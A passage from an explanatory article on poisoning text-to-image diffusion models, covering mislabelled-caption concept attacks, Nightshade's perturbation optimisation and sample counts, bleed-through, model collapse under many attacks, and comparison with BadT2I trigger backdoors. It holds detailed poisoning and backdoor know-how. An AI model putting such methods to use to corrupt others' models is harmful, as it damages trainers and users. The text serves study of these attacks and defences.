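The attacker can't change or delete the pairs other people supplied. Lu and colleagues also consider it more realistic to add data than to alter it, since altering it would mean breaking into the trainer's database. The attacker needs the open-source model only for the optimised poison. The simple attack requires only pictures and captions, so an ordinary internet user could attempt it.

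To attack "dog", the attacker picks an unrelated destination concept, such as "cat". The attacker gathers captions that contain the word "dog" and don't mention cats, along with pictures that clearly show cats and no part of a dog, then pairs each caption with a picture and posts them online. The false caption can go into the ALT text, a description stored in the web page that browsers display only when the image fails to load. Visitors see ordinary cat pictures, but a search engine that relies on ALT text may index them wrongly.

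During training, cat images captioned "dog" shift the denoiser's weights towards drawing cats for "dog", while correctly captioned pictures of dogs shift them back. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) describe such attacks as altering the associations between prompts and visual features, and add that the field lacked an intuitive framework for understanding these attacks.

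The training loss does show what a perfectly trained denoiser would do. Suppose a share $p$ of the pictures captioned "dog" show cats. The prediction with the lowest squared error is a weighted average:

$$\epsilon^*(z_t,t,c_{dog}) = w\,\epsilon_{cat}+(1-w)\,\epsilon_{dog},\qquad w=\frac{p\,q_{cat}(z_t)}{p\,q_{cat}(z_t)+(1-p)\,q_{dog}(z_t)}$$

Here $\epsilon_{cat}$ is the best prediction if the noisy picture $z_t$ started as a cat, and $q_{cat}(z_t)$ measures how likely $z_t$ is among noisy pictures of cats. The terms for dogs work the same way. At the first step of generation the image is pure noise, which fits both animals equally well, so $w$ equals $p$. Once a faint outline appears, $w$ moves towards 0 or 1, and the remaining steps finish whichever animal has begun to form. Unless the software amplifies the prompt's influence, a fraction $p$ of this generator's images show a cat. Only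 the pictures captioned "dog" are used to calculate $p$.

### How few pictures teach one word

Shan and colleagues measured concept sparsity in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images that many developers have used to train text-to-image models. Its captions contain 22,833 different English words, and the researchers treated the nouns among them as concepts. The word "dog" accounts for about 0.1% of the data, or 600,000 images. More than 92% of the concepts each account for less than 0.04%, or 240,000 images.

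Counting words misses images of the same concept under another name, such as "puppy" for "dog", so the researchers also measured sparsity by meaning. They used CLIP's text encoder to turn each concept into a vector and counted two concepts as related if their vectors were less than 4.8 apart, a limit based on the distances between synonyms. By this measure, more than 92% of concepts are each linked to less than 0.2% of the images, and the most common concept is linked to 4.17%.

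The table shows six words that people often use in prompts for the generator Midjourney. The numbers of images follow from the percentages.

| Word | Images with the word in the caption | Images related in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 0.17% (1.0 million) | 3.28% (19.7 million) |
| Dragon | 0.049% (294,000) | 0.104% (624,000) |
| Sculpture | 0.032% (192,000) | 0.98% (5.9 million) |
| Anime | 0.027% (162,000) | 0.036% (216,000) |
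| Neon | 0.024% (144,000) | 0.93% (5.6 million) |
| Alien | 0.0087% (52,000) | 0.012% (72,000) |

"Anime" and "neon" appear in captions about equally often, but "neon" has 26 times as many related images. The paper's abstract gives the number of training samples per concept as "on the order of thousands", but even "alien", the rarest word in the table, has more than 50,000. The abstract's estimate fits the much smaller dataset the researchers used to train their own model.

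### Two experiments

In the first experiment, Shan and colleagues trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on one million image-caption pairs from the public dataset Conceptual Captions. Each training run took eight days on an A100 GPU. They attacked 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles). The dataset contained an average of 2,260 clean samples related in meaning to each attacked concept.

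The second experiment started from three pretrained models: Stable Diffusion V2, SDXL and DeepFloyd. The researchers trained each one further on 100,000 image-caption pairs chosen at random from LAION, plus the poisoned samples. These models were harder to corrupt because they had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean samples.

In the table, success means an image no longer showed the attacked concept. The two middle columns are calculated from the dataset sizes, and figures marked "about" are estimates.

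| Training | Poison samples | Share of all data in the run | Share of data on the concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 500 | 0.05% | 18% | 77% (CLIP), 82% (human) |
| From scratch | 1,000 | 0.10% | 31% | 92% (CLIP), 98% (human) |
| Update | 750 | 0.74% | about 82% | 85% (both) |
| Update | 1,000 | 0.99% | about 86% | over 90% |

People generally judged the attack more successful than the CLIP classifier did. This may be because CLIP can still recognise a badly deformed dog as a dog, while a person may say the prompt describes it poorly.

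The effect on the finished models grew quickly between 500 and 1,000 poisoned samples. In the example images from SDXL, 500 poisoned samples changed little, but with 1,000 the model drew cats for "dog" and cows for "car".

### The right denominator

For the model trained from scratch, the same 500 poison samples give two very different percentages:

$$\frac{500}{1{,}000{,}000+500}\approx 0.05\%\qquad\qquad\frac{500}{2{,}260+500}\approx 18\%$$

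The attack uses 500 poison samples against 2,260 clean images of the concept. The ratio of poison to clean samples is therefore 22%, and poison makes up 18% of the concept's images. Shan and colleagues state the old rule for indiscriminate attacks in both forms, as a 20% ratio of poison to clean samples and as a 20% share of the training set. Either form nearly holds here if it is applied to the concept alone, although 500 samples look astonishingly few when compared with the whole training set.

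The match is looser than it looks, because nobody had established 20% as a minimum. Shan and colleagues cite two papers for the figure, and one of them, by Lu and colleagues, lists earlier attacks that used anywhere from a few per cent of poison to 40%. When Lu and colleagues flipped labels at a rate of 3%, a classifier's accuracy barely fell, but the false labels were spread across all ten classes. If all of those false labels had named a single class, and the ten classes were equal in size, the poison would have made up 23% of the examples with that label.

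Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) had already measured poison this way for classifiers in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. They chose a group of similar inputs, such as faces of people of one age and race, and set the number of poison samples as a multiple of the group's size. With 126 poison samples, they raised a classifier's error rate on one group of CIFAR-10 images to 74%, while its accuracy on other images stayed about the same. They had to find suitable groups by clustering the data or using extra annotations, but the words in captions already divide a text-to-image model's training data into groups.

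Jang and colleagues later relied on concept sparsity when they tied their hidden logo to a single word or phrase, so that fewer clean images would counteract it.

A poison share of 18% doesn't by itself explain a success rate of around 80%, since a model that learned its training data perfectly would draw the destination concept only 18% of the time. Some of the gap arises because the success rate counts any image that fails to show a dog, including a botched one. The way the 18% was calculated may explain more of it. The 2,260 clean samples include pictures captioned with related words, whereas every poison caption contained the attacked word itself, so the poison's share of captions with that exact word was probably well above 18%.

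The 986,000 clean samples from the original training were no longer in the training data when the models were updated, so they could not correct the denoiser. The 750 poison samples equal less than 0.1% of that original set, but the more relevant comparison is with the clean, related pictures in the update. If such pictures were as common there as in a pretraining set of 600 million images, a random 100,000 pairs would include only about 160 of them, and the poison samples would outnumber them by more than four to one. The paper's appendix gives the size of the update as 50,000 pairs, which would make the ratio about twice as large.

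Even so, the original training offered some protection. By the same estimate, 500 poison samples would have made up about 75% of the update's data on the concept, yet they had little visible effect on SDXL. The 18% figure therefore can't serve as a rule for updates. The number of samples needed may also depend on the size of the update, which could be larger in practice than in the experiment. In language models, however, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 50 to 90 samples were enough in fine-tuning whether the clean dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

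If the ratio of 22% also held for a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, an attacker would need about 16,000 samples for "alien", 138,000 for "dragon" and 4.4 million for "portrait". These estimates are extrapolated from a dataset 600 times smaller. They are far below the 120 million samples that make up 20% of the whole collection, but far above 500.

### Which concepts are easiest to corrupt

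Shan and colleagues compared attacks on 15 objects that differ in how often they appear in the training data, to test whether rare concepts are easier to attack. The attack worked better on the rarer objects. Its success correlated strongly with the number of images related in meaning to the object, but only weakly with the number of captions containing the object's name.

The likely explanation is that the text encoder gives related words such as "puppy" and "dog" similar vectors, so a correctly captioned picture of a puppy also teaches the denoiser what to draw for "dog". An attacker who poisons "sculpture" therefore has to outweigh clean pictures of statues and carvings as well as the relatively few whose captions use the word itself. "Anime" is about as common as "sculpture" in LAION-Aesthetic but has few close neighbours, so there is less clean data to outweigh.

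Attacks on rare concepts may also succeed more often because models learn those concepts less well. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), which did not involve poisoning, found that models trained on captioned images classify rare concepts less accurately, and that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of examples. If a clean generator draws a rare object badly, some of its failures will count as successes for the attacker. The clean models' "success rate" of up to 8% covers all the concepts, so the rate for the rarest could have been higher.

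Styles were easier to corrupt than objects in all four models. Shan and colleagues suggest that this is because a style usually shows in the whole image, while an object occupies only part of it. The training loss adds up errors over the whole image, so a cartoon captioned as a Cubist painting gives the denoiser a misleading signal almost everywhere. A cat captioned as a dog gives a misleading signal mainly where the animal is, because the background fits either caption.

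The classifier's categories may exaggerate the difference between styles and objects. The paper's list of styles includes Cubism, Analytical Cubism and Synthetic Cubism, so a small change in a picture could move it into another category and count as a successful attack. Few of the object categories are so similar. Zhai and colleagues' trigger backdoors showed no similar advantage for styles.

### Why the false captions give the attack away

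This attack is weak because the picture and caption visibly don't match. An attacker can hide the caption from website visitors by putting it in the ALT text, but the trainer collects both picture and caption, and the usual filter for mismatched pairs can catch most of this poison.

The number of samples needed makes the problem worse, because the attacker doesn't know which websites a trainer will scrape or when. Shan and colleagues expect that much of any poison posted online will never reach a training set. If a trainer collected one sample in ten, the attacker would have to post 10,000 mislabelled pictures to get 1,000 into the data, and more to replace those the filter removed. To avoid this, the attacker needs pictures that look like dogs and match their captions but still teach the model to draw cats.

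## How does Nightshade make the poison stronger and harder to see?

Nightshade alters a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the photograph affects a generator's training much as a picture of a cat would. The caption can therefore truthfully describe a dog. The method also selects captions and destination images that reinforce one another, so each sample has more effect. With about 100 such samples, Shan and colleagues corrupted concepts in all four of the models they had earlier attacked with mislabelled pictures. The earlier attack needed more than five times as many samples.

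### Why Glaze was not enough

Glaze and Mist, which protect an artist's style against small-scale fine-tuning, also hide misleading features in pictures that look unchanged. Their task is easier than Nightshade's because few clean pictures counteract the altered ones. Most or all of the training pictures are altered, and according to Ding and colleagues, this kind of fine-tuning teaches a very specific style that the base model has not learned.

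An attack on "dog" in a base model has to overcome the many correctly labelled pictures of dogs the model was trained on. When Shan and colleagues adapted Glaze to this task, a successful attack needed 800 poisoned samples, about as many as plain mislabelling. Shifting the images' features made the poison harder to see but no stronger.

### Samples that pull in the same direction

Clean training images of the same concept vary widely. One picture with "dog" in its caption may show a crowded beach with a dog in the distance, and another may show a cartoon dog on a mug. Each changes the denoiser's weights in a somewhat different direction. Shan and colleagues argue that these changes partly cancel out, which slows learning of the concept, and that an attacker can make the poison stronger by making its samples more alike.

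A simplified calculation shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose each of $n$ clean samples moves the weights by an average amount $\bar a$ towards drawing dogs for "dog", and each of $m$ poison samples moves them by an average amount $\bar b$ towards drawing cats. If we ignore the rest of the dataset and the order of training, the poison prevails when

$$m\,\bar b>n\,\bar a,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{m}{n}>\frac{\bar a}{\bar b}$$

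If the average poison sample has ten times the effect of the average clean one, the attacker needs only one poison sample for every ten clean ones.

To increase $\bar b$, the attacker first looks for captions that centre on the attacked concept. The text encoder of an open-source generator converts the word "dog" and each candidate caption into vectors, and the attacker ranks the captions by their cosine similarity to the word. "A photo of a brown dog" should therefore rank above a long caption about a family holiday that mentions a dog. Nightshade keeps the 5,000 most similar captions and draws the required number at random, so that a defender can't find the same captions by repeating the selection. The paper also gives 5,000 as the size of the collection from which the captions came, so it is unclear how selective this step was in the experiments.

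The attacker then uses the generator to make pictures of the destination concept, called anchor images, from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a cat" or, for a style, "a painting in style of cubism". The generated pictures show what the model already treats as a typical cat, whereas photographs of cats from the web would vary as much as the clean pictures of dogs.

### A picture of a dog with the features of a cat

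Captions about dogs paired with generated cats would still be dirty-label poison, which a filter or a person can spot. Nightshade therefore uses the cats only as a guide. For each caption, the attacker takes the natural photograph $x_t$ that came with it, picks one anchor image $x^a$, and searches for a small change $\delta$ to the photograph that minimises

$$\big\lVert F(x_t+\delta)-F(x^a)\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_{LPIPS}-p,\;0\big)$$

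$F$ is the part of the attacker's generator that converts an image into features. In Stable Diffusion, this part is the encoder of the image autoencoder. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the altered photograph and those of the anchor, so reducing it moves the dog's features towards the cat's. The second term limits the visible change. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, based on the features of a recognition network, and $p$ is the largest difference the attacker allows, 0.07 in the experiments. The second term is zero up to that limit, then grows with the excess at a rate set by $\lambda$.

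The optimisation ran for 500 steps and averaged 94 seconds per picture on a Titan RTX graphics card, so 100 pictures would take about two and a half hours. The attacker posts the altered picture with its caption and doesn't need the anchor again.

The change works because Stable Diffusion's denoiser trains on latents, not pixels. If an image's latent resembles a cat's while the caption's text vectors stand for "dog", training on the pair has nearly the same effect as training on a cat picture mislabelled "dog". A person who checks the pair sees a dog with a truthful caption, so the sample looks clean-label even though its caption doesn't match the features the denoiser trains on. Pan and colleagues' clean-label perturbations, which targeted a classifier rather than a generator's encoder, did not have this effect.

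The trainer's encoder has to respond to $\delta$ much as the attacker's did. This is a reasonable assumption for the Stable Diffusion family. Ding and colleagues note that all 1.x versions share one autoencoder, that the 2.x versions kept its encoder, and that SDXL uses the same design with new weights.

### How many samples the attack needed

When Shan and colleagues repeated their earlier experiments with the new poison, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 samples and more than 84% with 200. Of the images that still showed the attacked concept, people considered only 40% usable at 25 poison samples and only 20% at 50.

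The updates give the clearest comparison with mislabelled pictures. If a random 100,000 clean pairs include about 160 related to the average attacked concept, then 100 Nightshade samples make up less than 40% of the update's data on that concept. Plain mislabelling had little visible effect on SDXL even with 500 samples, which made up about 75% of the data on the concept. The paper reports no test that separates the effect of the captions from that of the anchors, so it is hard to say which made the difference.

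The cross-attention layers changed as expected. In a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 2, the attention map for the word "hat" highlighted the shape of a hat. After an update with 200 poison samples, it highlighted a banana, the destination concept.

When Shan and colleagues added more clean pictures of related concepts to the training data for the model they trained from scratch, the number of poison samples needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion, averaging 2% of the related clean data. In the simplified calculation above, this would mean that a poison sample has about 50 times the effect of a related clean one. Part of that factor comes from counting clean pictures with captions such as "puppy", which affect "dog" only indirectly. The 2% also looks somewhat optimistic compared with the main results, where 50 poison samples equaled 2.2% of the average 2,260 related pictures but succeeded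 only 70% to 80% of the time.

If the ratio held for a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, an attacker would need about 1,400 samples for "alien", 12,500 for "dragon" and 390,000 for "portrait". These are roughly a tenth of the estimates for plain mislabelling, but for common concepts they are still far above 100.

### Other models, other prompts and later training

An attacker may not know which model the trainer uses. Shan and colleagues therefore made poison with each of their four models and used 200 samples to attack each of the others. The table shows the attack success rate, with the attacker's model on the left and the trainer's model at the top.

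| Attacker's model | Trained from scratch | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The success rate never fell below 72%, and poison made with SDXL worked almost as well on other models as on SDXL itself. Similar encoders may explain some of this but can't explain all of it, because DeepFloyd has a different architecture. Shan and colleagues suggest that SDXL, as the better model, extracts more general features.

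The wording of the prompt made little difference to the attack's success. Nightshade tested more than 300 prompts per concept on SDXL. Prompts for a dog placed it in the Amazon rainforest, showed it from behind, made it blue or asked for it in the style of Van Gogh. The attack's success rate ranged from 89% to 91%. Prompts of more than 30 words, adapted from a showcase of Midjourney images, still gave the wrong result more than 80% of the time.

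The attack also survived some further training. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples and then updated it on 200,000 clean pairs, after which the attack's success rate fell only to 84%. The attack may be less durable than this suggests, because they chose the clean pairs at random. By the same estimate as before, only about 330 of them would have concerned the attacked concept, fewer than the number of poison samples. The test shows that a modest general update doesn't repair the concept, but deliberately adding thousands of pictures of dogs might.

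### Damage to neighbouring concepts

An attack on the word "dog" also damages concepts with similar text vectors, an effect that Shan and colleagues call bleed-through. The operator of a generator would therefore gain little by replacing "dog" with "big puppy" in every prompt.

Nightshade measured how bleed-through in SDXL varies with the distance between a concept's text vector and the attacked concept's vector. The last three columns show how often the model failed to draw the concept after an attack with 100, 200 or 300 samples.

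| Distance from the attacked concept | Average number of concepts | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Clean models also fail up to 8% of the time, so the last row shows no measurable damage. One attack therefore affects about 70 of 2,000 concepts to some extent. Once the attacked concept has failed, more poison samples hardly change its result, but they continue to damage other concepts more. At distances between 6 and 9, the failure rate more than doubled when the number of samples rose from 100 to 300.

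Text vectors don't capture every relationship between concepts. "Fantasy art" and "a dragon" are far apart by this measure, yet poisoning "fantasy art" affected dragons and paintings by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan. It didn't affect Van Gogh's style. The model had probably learned fantasy art, dragons and Whelan's work from largely the same pictures.

Shan and colleagues tested this more widely with 195 artists. They poisoned 28 art styles, then asked for paintings by artists known for those styles without naming the style. After an attack on Cubism, for example, they asked for a painting by Picasso. With 200 poison samples, the results fell outside the artist's style 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The paper gives no figure for clean models on these prompts, so some of the failures may come from artists whose work the classifier would have assigned to another style anyway.

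An attacker can also increase the bleed-through by taking the captions closest in meaning to "dog" from all of LAION-5B, rather than requiring the word in every caption. This adds captions about puppies and hounds. With 200 samples, the failure rate for concepts at distances of 3 to 6 from the attacked concept rose from 79% to 90%, while the rate for the attacked concept fell by two percentage points.

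### Hundreds of attacks on one model

Two attacks can coexist in the same model. Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" towards "cat" and "fantasy art" towards "impressionism", with 100 samples each. A prompt that contained both terms produced a cat in an impressionist style. They showed example images but didn't measure how often this worked.

Attacking more nouns in the same model damaged everything it drew. The researchers picked nouns at random from the training data, poisoned each with 100 samples, and tested the resulting models on 20,000 ordinary captions.

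| Concepts attacked | SDXL: CLIP score | SDXL: FID | From scratch: CLIP score | From scratch: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | n/a | n/a | 0.22 | 44.2 |

With 250 concepts attacked, SDXL did worse than AttnGAN, a text-to-image GAN from 2017 with an FID of 35.5. SDXL's images of "a person", "a painting" and "seashell" were visibly worse, even though none of these concepts had been attacked. With 500 or more concepts attacked, these images looked like random noise.

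At 100 samples each, 250 attacks require 25,000 poison samples. Added to an update of 100,000 clean pairs, these make up a fifth of the data, the share researchers had long assumed an indiscriminate attack would need. They make up a third if the update contained only 50,000 pairs, as the paper's appendix states. The result for the model trained from scratch is more surprising, because it reached an FID of 36.1 after 500 attacks, when poison made up less than 5% of its training data.

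Bleed-through may account for some of this damage. If each concept has about 70 others within a distance of 9, and the attacker picks 250 of 2,000 concepts at random, a concept will have eight or nine attacked neighbours on average, each pulling it towards a different destination. Shan and colleagues also proposed a broader explanation. A diffusion model first forms coarse features, such as the outline of a medium-sized animal, and then refines them, so an attack on one concept may slightly damage features that many others share.

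### Why the whole model fails

Ding and colleagues tried to put this explanation on a theoretical footing. They represent the learning of cross-attention as a matching problem between two graphs. Each point in one graph stands for a text, each point in the other stands for a picture, and the connections between points show how similar they are. The captioned training images tell the learner which text belongs with which picture. To measure how hard the matching is, they define alignment difficulty (AD) for $N$ pairs of pictures $x$ and captions $y$:

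$$AD=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i D(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{img}(x_i,x_k)-D_{txt}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

The first part is the average mismatch between a picture and its own caption. The second part compares pairs with one another, since similar pictures should have similar captions. A picture of a cat captioned "dog" raises the first part because the caption is wrong, and it can raise the second because the picture resembles other cat pictures but has a different caption. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.8.

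Poisoning one concept barely changes AD in a large dataset, so the model can learn the false association as easily as a true one and leave other concepts intact. Ding and colleagues prove that an attacker who poisons many concepts can arrange the poison so that AD rises with the number of concepts attacked. The proof assumes that clean pictures and captions of different concepts are fully separate. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the model collapses once AD exceeds what it can learn. Each word would then become linked to a weighted average of conflicting pictures, which may resemble nothing. They could not calculate the AD at which the collapse should happen.

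The idea was tested by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with only 40 poison samples per attacked concept. The table gives the results for concepts that were not attacked. An image counted as correct if its CLIP score exceeded a threshold that 90% of the clean model's images pass.

| Concepts attacked | Poison in the data | AD, mislabelled pictures | Correct images | AD, Nightshade pictures | Correct images |
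|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 90.0% | 0.441 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 65.6% | 0.446 | 71.7% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 43.5% | 0.453 | 62.5% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 34.0% | 0.465 | 54.8% |

For each kind of poison, the generated images got worse as AD rose. Openly mislabelled pictures did more damage per sample than disguised ones, which is expected if the disguise moves a dog's features only part of the way towards a cat's.

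AD is much less useful for comparing the two kinds of poison. Five hundred attacks with Nightshade pictures gave a slightly lower AD than 100 attacks with mislabelled ones, yet the model did considerably worse. This is probably because Ding and colleagues calculated AD from CLIP's vectors, and CLIP still recognises the altered photograph as a dog. The denoiser, however, trains on the latent, where the mismatch is greater.

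The number of concepts and the amount of poison rose together in the experiment, so their effects also can't be separated. For mislabelled pictures, the first part of AD grew almost exactly in proportion to the share of poison, while the second part fell slightly. AD therefore mainly measured how much of the data carried a wrong caption.

A test on CIFAR-10 gives some evidence that variety matters too. Ding and colleagues added 3,000 mislabelled pictures for each attacked class. When they attacked eight of the ten classes, poison made up about a third of the data, but the generator still drew the other two correctly 87% of the time, compared with 96% for a clean model. They conclude that ten classes are simple enough for the model to learn the false associations without collapsing. But the results were erratic, since attacking only two classes reduced accuracy on the other eight to 62%.

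The cross-attention maps offer more direct evidence. As the number of attacks rose, the maps for the unattacked words "seashell" and "balloon" became scattered noise. For prompts with two objects, the maps for both became nearly identical, as if the model could no longer tell the words apart. This confirms that the link between words and image regions had broken down, but not that the breakdown began in the cross-attention layers. A model that draws noise for any other reason would probably produce noisy maps too.

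Ordinary bleed-through may also have reached these words. Ding and colleagues treated concepts as unrelated if their text vectors were more than 4.8 apart, but the measurements on SDXL had shown damage at distances of up to 9. The two explanations could both be true, since many overlapping attacks on neighbouring words would create the kind of conflicting associations that the conjecture describes.

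Something other than cross-attention also affected the outcome. With the same 100 attacks and therefore the same AD, the share of images that both matched their prompts and looked good was 58% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50% for SDXL and 18% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Many of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 were a single block of colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that its decoder, fine-tuned on high-quality pictures, cannot turn unusual latents into anything recognisable.

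Four of the five researchers on this study had also worked on Nightshade, so it confirms the collapse with new training runs but is not an independent replication. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) considers an attacker who wants to plant backdoors for many concepts and keep the model usable, so its method tries to prevent the collapse. It adopts the alignment-based explanation and attributes part of the instability to poisoned concepts whose cross-attention falls on overlapping regions of the image.

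## How do attacks on a concept differ from trigger backdoors in threat model and effect?

Most users never see the effect of a trigger backdoor, but anyone who uses the attacked word can see the effect of a concept attack. Two attacks that turn dogs into cats show the difference most clearly. In BadT2I, Zhai and colleagues used a hidden character as the trigger, while Shan and colleagues added mislabelled pictures to an otherwise normal training run.

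### Four prompts in two models

The table shows what a user should expect from the model with BadT2I's backdoor and from a model poisoned with enough mislabelled pictures.

| Prompt | Backdoored model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | Dog | Usually a cat |
| Hidden character, then "dog" | Cat about two times in three | Usually a cat |
| "Puppy" | Puppy | Often something else |
| "Car" | Car | Car |

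Some of these entries are inferences. For example, Zhai and colleagues did not report how often the backdoored model still draws a dog when the hidden character is absent. They measured FID on 10,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, but a failure confined to dogs would hardly have changed that score because most of the captions don't involve dogs. The regularisation term in their loss, which protects the word's ordinary meaning, is a better reason to expect a dog.

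Zhai and colleagues chose regularisation pictures whose captions contained "dog" or "dogs", so nothing protected "puppy" directly. But the text encoder gives "puppy" a vector similar to that of "dog", so the protection should extend to it. In the poisoned model, the same similarity spreads the damage from "dog" to "puppy". Shan and colleagues measured this bleed-through only with Nightshade's optimised poison, though plain mislabelled pictures should cause it too.

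Neither attack should affect cars, but a prompt with the hidden character followed by "car" is untested. In BadT2I's dog-to-cat training, every caption that contained the character also mentioned a dog, so the training included no example in which the character should have no effect.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor succeeded 65.8% of the time, and a concept attack using 750 mislabelled pictures succeeded 85% of the time in updates of existing models. These rates do not establish that the concept attack worked better.

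Zhai and colleagues' classifier labelled each generated image as either a dog or a cat, whereas Shan and colleagues counted every image that CLIP did not label as the attacked concept. Suppose the attacked concept is "dog" and the model produces 60 cats, 25 dogs and 15 shapeless animals. CLIP might label none of the shapeless animals as a dog, which would give a success rate of 75%. The two-way classifier would label each of them as a cat or a dog, so its rate could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. The figures also come from different versions of Stable Diffusion, and those of Shan and colleagues are averages over 121 concepts.

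The amounts of poison are just as hard to compare. BadT2I used only 250 cat pictures with altered captions, but its training ran for 8,000 steps of 16 pictures each. The whole set had 500 pictures, so the denoiser was trained on each one about 256 times. An attacker who runs the training can repeat the poison as often as necessary, while someone who posts pictures online can't control how often a model is trained on them.

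### The two attacks compared

| | BadT2I, dog to cat | Mislabelled pictures, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Runs the training and writes the loss | Adds captioned pictures to somebody else's data |
| Poison needed | 250 cat pictures with altered captions, plus 250 ordinary dog pictures | 500 to 1,000 cat pictures, depending on the model |
| What activates the effect | An invisible character at the start of a prompt about a dog | The word "dog" |
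| Who is affected | People who use the attacker's model and whose prompt contains the character | Everyone who asks the model for a dog |
| Other prompts | Average image quality unchanged | Related words damaged, distant ones intact (measured with Nightshade poison) |
| Persistence | Untested for this backdoor; a patch backdoor survived 10,000 further steps | Untested for this poison; Nightshade poison still worked 84% of the time after 200,000 clean pairs |
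| How a user would notice | Probably never, unless the character gets into a prompt by accident | By asking for a dog |
| Purpose | Hidden control of the output | Deterring unauthorised scraping |

The last row lists the purposes the researchers had in mind, but other people could use either method differently. Zhai and colleagues mention evading content filters and two protective uses of backdoors. A model's owner could plant a harmless backdoor as a watermark, and the owner of private pictures could use one to find out whether somebody had trained on them. Both protective uses depend on a secret that only the owner can check.

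Shan and colleagues want to raise the cost of scraping pictures without permission. Artists and studios can currently put their work on opt-out lists or ask crawlers to stay away in a robots.txt file, but they can't enforce these requests or reliably find out who ignored them. Shan and colleagues imagine Disney poisoning its pictures of Cinderella and agreeing with other companies to poison a shared concept such as "mermaid".

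For this purpose, the poison should be hard to spot in the dataset, but the damage to the model should be obvious, because a company that never noticed it would have no reason to change its behaviour. A backdoor attacker would gain nothing from a filter that removed every poisoned picture, but Shan and colleagues say such a filter would still serve the owners, since the company would no longer be training on their work.

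### Is "dog" simply a common trigger?

A concept attack could be seen as just a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary word such as "dog", and some researchers use the terms this way. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) reproduced a version of Nightshade and labelled "dog" as the trigger in their results.

Under the stealth condition set out by Rawat and colleagues, a perfect backdoor needs a trigger with zero probability in normal use if the generator takes no prompts and its normal output never includes the attacker's images. The argument applies to text-to-image models only when each prompt is considered separately, because a clean model also draws cats, but a cat is the wrong picture for someone who asked for a dog. If ordinary users also type a prompt that activates the attack, the attack can't be both reliable and stealthy.

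Let $q$ be the share of ordinary prompts that contain the activating word or character, and $s$ the attack's success rate on those prompts. The share of ordinary pictures that come out wrong is then

$$\Pr(\text{wrong picture})\approx q\,s$$

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, one in a thousand mentions a dog, and an attack on the concept "dog" succeeds 90% of the time. About 900 prompts will produce the wrong animal. If a backdoor instead needs a zero-width space at the start of the prompt, almost no ordinary prompts will trigger it, although text copied from a web page occasionally contains one. A concept attack is therefore visible to people who use the attacked word, even if the poison pictures are made to look more natural.

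Trigger backdoors and concept attacks share a mechanism: both teach the denoiser to link a text vector to the wrong kind of picture. If we remove the hidden character from BadT2I's training captions, the object loss trains the denoiser to treat "dog" as the original model treats "cat". Cat pictures mislabelled as dogs have the same effect. But this conflicts with the regularisation term, which trains the denoiser to keep drawing dogs for the same word. With the hidden character in place, the denoiser can satisfy both terms.

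A backdoor attacker deliberately adds correctly captioned pictures of dogs to keep the ordinary meaning of "dog" intact. In a concept attack, the trainer's own data supplies these pictures, and the attacker has to outweigh them. A backdoor also tends to last longer, because new captions about dogs rarely contain the hidden character and so do little to weaken it, whereas every new, correctly captioned picture of a dog works against a concept attack.

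The objection is also right that $q$ can take any value. Few prompts will name a little-known illustrator, so an attack on that name could go unnoticed for a long time. But the people who type the name want that illustrator's style, and the attack keeps them from getting it. Using a zero-width space as a trigger doesn't cause this kind of loss, because the character had no meaning before the attack.

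### A trigger made of common words

The phrase "I love diffusion", which Zhai and colleagues also used as a trigger, falls between these extremes. The text encoder splits it into four common tokens: "i", "love", "dif" and "fusion". The researchers first trained the pixel backdoor by putting the phrase in front of the captions of pictures with the patch. The patch, a landscape in the corner of the image, then also appeared for prompts that contained only some of the words, so a user who wrote about love might have triggered it by accident.

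They fixed this by changing the captions in the regularisation term. Half the time, they put some of the trigger's words, but never the whole phrase, before an ordinary caption. The other half, they inserted the whole phrase somewhere other than the beginning. In both cases, the denoiser had to match the clean model's predictions. Afterwards, the patch appeared only when the prompt began with the whole phrase. Zhai and colleagues showed this with example images but gave no rates, so occasional accidental activation remains possible.

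The attacker therefore had to train the model so that the backdoor stayed hidden. The first version was meant to be a backdoor, but it behaved partly like a concept attack on several common words.

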